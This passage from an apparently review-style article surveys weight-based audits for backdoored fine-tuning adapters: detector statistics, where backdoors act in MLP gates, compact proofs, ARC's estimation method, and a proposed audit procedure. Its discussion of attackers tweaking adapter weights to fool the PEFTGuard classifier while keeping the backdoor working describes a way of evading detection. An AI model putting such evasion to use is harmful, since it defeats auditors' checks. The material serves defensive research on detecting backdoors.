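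On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the statistic's AUC fell to 0.65 because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the poisoning did. The cut-off calibrated for rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. In the successful test, the clean adapters had all learned the same task with nothing added, so the statistic may detect any extra rule in the training data, malicious or not.

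As an alternative, Lelle ran each adapter on a set of test phrases and looked for unusual responses. The cut-off from the smaller Qwen model worked unchanged on the larger one. But when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, this test missed six of the 30 backdoored adapters on the smaller model, all of which the weight statistic caught.

In the same study, the weights changed most in the MLPs, particularly in the gate matrices. To test where an intervention had an effect, Lelle replaced the outputs of one type of matrix in four neighbouring layers with those of a clean adapter. The backdoor originally worked on 73% of prompts. Replacing the outputs of attention value matrices never reduced this below 47%, but replacing gate outputs reduced it to 10%, and replacing the outputs of the MLPs' final matrices reduced it to 3%. The MLPs were therefore influential, as expected from the weight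 changes.

Lelle concludes that ranking the matrices within the MLP by their weights gave the wrong order. That conclusion is less secure because the final matrix's output is the output of the whole MLP, so replacing that output also removes whatever the gate contributed. The experiment also used only one backdoored adapter and 30 prompts.

All these results assume that the attacker isn't trying to fool the detector. *PEFTGuard* also tested attackers who adjust an adapter's weights until the classifier labels it clean. With one common method, the smallest adjustments fooled the classifier for 16% of adapters, and the backdoor still worked 98% of the time. The largest adjustments fooled it every time, but the backdoor's average success fell to 46%. Success varied widely between adapters, so an attacker could probably keep the ones whose backdoor still worked. Neither Puertolas Merenciano and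 colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested their detectors against such an attacker.

### Proving behaviour from weights

A detector makes a statistical guess based on other adapters, while a proof would derive a guarantee from the weights of the model being audited. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) attempted such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP. The models' task was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

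The weights show how the models do the task. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, and it copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this to write shorter and shorter proofs that the models reach a minimum accuracy.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
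| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and show that the rest follow | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group similar small numbers together and assume the worst case for each group | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two of the combined matrices with simple approximations | About 2 million | 61.0% |

The guarantee weakens because a proof must cover the worst case for everything it leaves unexplained. Suppose a calculation has 100 unexplained terms of magnitude 0.1, with unknown signs. If the signs are unrelated, the total typically has a magnitude of about 1, but a proof must allow for 10. In deeper networks, such errors multiply from layer to layer. Gross and colleagues call this a key obstacle, and they suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't accumulate in practice.

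Even a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% is far too low for an auditor worried about backdoors. It allows about 787,000 wrong answers, while a typical model gets only about 13,000 wrong, and a backdoor needs only one input. The guarantee also applies to accuracy over a stated set of inputs, here all sequences with equal probability, and nobody can write down such a set for ordinary conversation.

### Estimating behaviour from weights

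The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, gives up certainty for tighter answers. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes its plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that such estimates are possible in a simple case.

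Their method passes a description of all inputs through the network, instead of one input at a time. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a standard bell curve, and a neuron computes ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂). The weighted sum follows a bell curve with variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. We can therefore calculate, without running the neuron, that its activation averages 0.40 and exceeds 3 about once in 740 inputs.

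After the first layer, the activations no longer follow a bell curve, so Wu and colleagues track their averages, covariances and some higher-order statistics that describe the departure from that shape. They can calculate exactly how matrix multiplications change these statistics, but they approximate the effect of each activation function.

For random networks with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions were 10 to 100 times as accurate as sampling with the same compute, measured by squared error. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

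The results for rare events matter most to an audit. The method estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a typical error below 30%, using roughly the compute needed for 5,695 samples. That many samples would almost certainly contain no such event.

However, these networks had random weights and inputs drawn from a known normal distribution. Wu and colleagues list trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary as open problems. They expect both to require a record of how the weights were trained or selected, which a person who downloads an adapter doesn't have. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, an attacker can give some kinds of networks backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights.

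### Whether weights have meaning without data

Apart from these technical limits, there is a more basic disagreement about whether weights alone can reveal anything relevant to safety. Sceptics give the example of a classifier that separates A from B. An analyst who knew every weight still couldn't tell whether the classifier was safe without knowing what A and B are. The same weights might be harmless for sorting photographs of fruit and dangerous for choosing targets.

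One reply is that a well-trained model has to reflect its training data, so we should be able to recover the meaning from its weights. Sceptics answer that training can discard whatever doesn't help with the task. They add that weights can't reveal a missing concept. For example, if a model fails to consider a patient's allergies, no component will represent that omission.

Supporters of weight-based methods point out that data can mislead too, because activations contain patterns from the text that the model never uses, whereas the weights define what the model does with its activations. Data is also least helpful for rare behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations, on which sparse autoencoders scored 0.70 when half the examples contained the concept but only 0.24 when 1% did.

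The sceptics' example is a little too strong for language models. A language model's first and last matrices connect it to a known vocabulary, so an analyst knows what some of the As and Bs are. That is how the "HACK" tokens became visible in a poisoned adapter. But an analyst can know that a weight raises a word's probability without knowing whether that is bad. In the tiny transformer, only the training text shows that the weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful.

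The two sides are partly discussing different claims. The data doesn't affect whether a path exists, but it does affect how often the model uses the path and whether using it causes harm. Most safety questions are about use or harm.

### A workable order for an audit

An audit can still begin with the weights, provided that later steps test what they suggest.

1. Nominate candidates from the weights. If the base model is available, list the matrices that didn't change and rank the rest by scores that don't depend on arbitrary scaling. Then add a random sample of components that the ranking passed over. In the screening example with a cut-off of 2, testing 500 of the 9,491 unflagged connections would turn up about seven that matter. The auditor could then estimate that the ranking had missed somewhere between 50 and 300 in total.

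2. Run the model on varied inputs. These should include ordinary text, the kinds of input the model will meet in use, and prompts built from tokens that the weights suggest, since a trigger may not occur in any existing dataset. This step shows which candidates are ever active, how open their gates are, and whether their contributions are positive or negative. It doesn't establish importance, as the audit of mixture-of-experts models showed when activity statistics failed to predict which experts mattered.

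3. Intervene on the candidates, first singly and then in groups. Single interventions can miss components that have backups, and the replacement value can change the result. With an adapter, the auditor has a natural replacement, because the base model's activations on the same prompt show what the component would have done without the fine-tuning.

4. State which step supports each claim. "Fine-tuning left the first ten layers unchanged" needs only the weights. "This direction responds to the trigger" needs runs, and "removing these three neurons together stops the behaviour" needs a joint intervention. A report that an audit found no backdoor should list the prompts and combinations of components the auditor tried, and say whether the detector had ever seen adapters trained by the same method.
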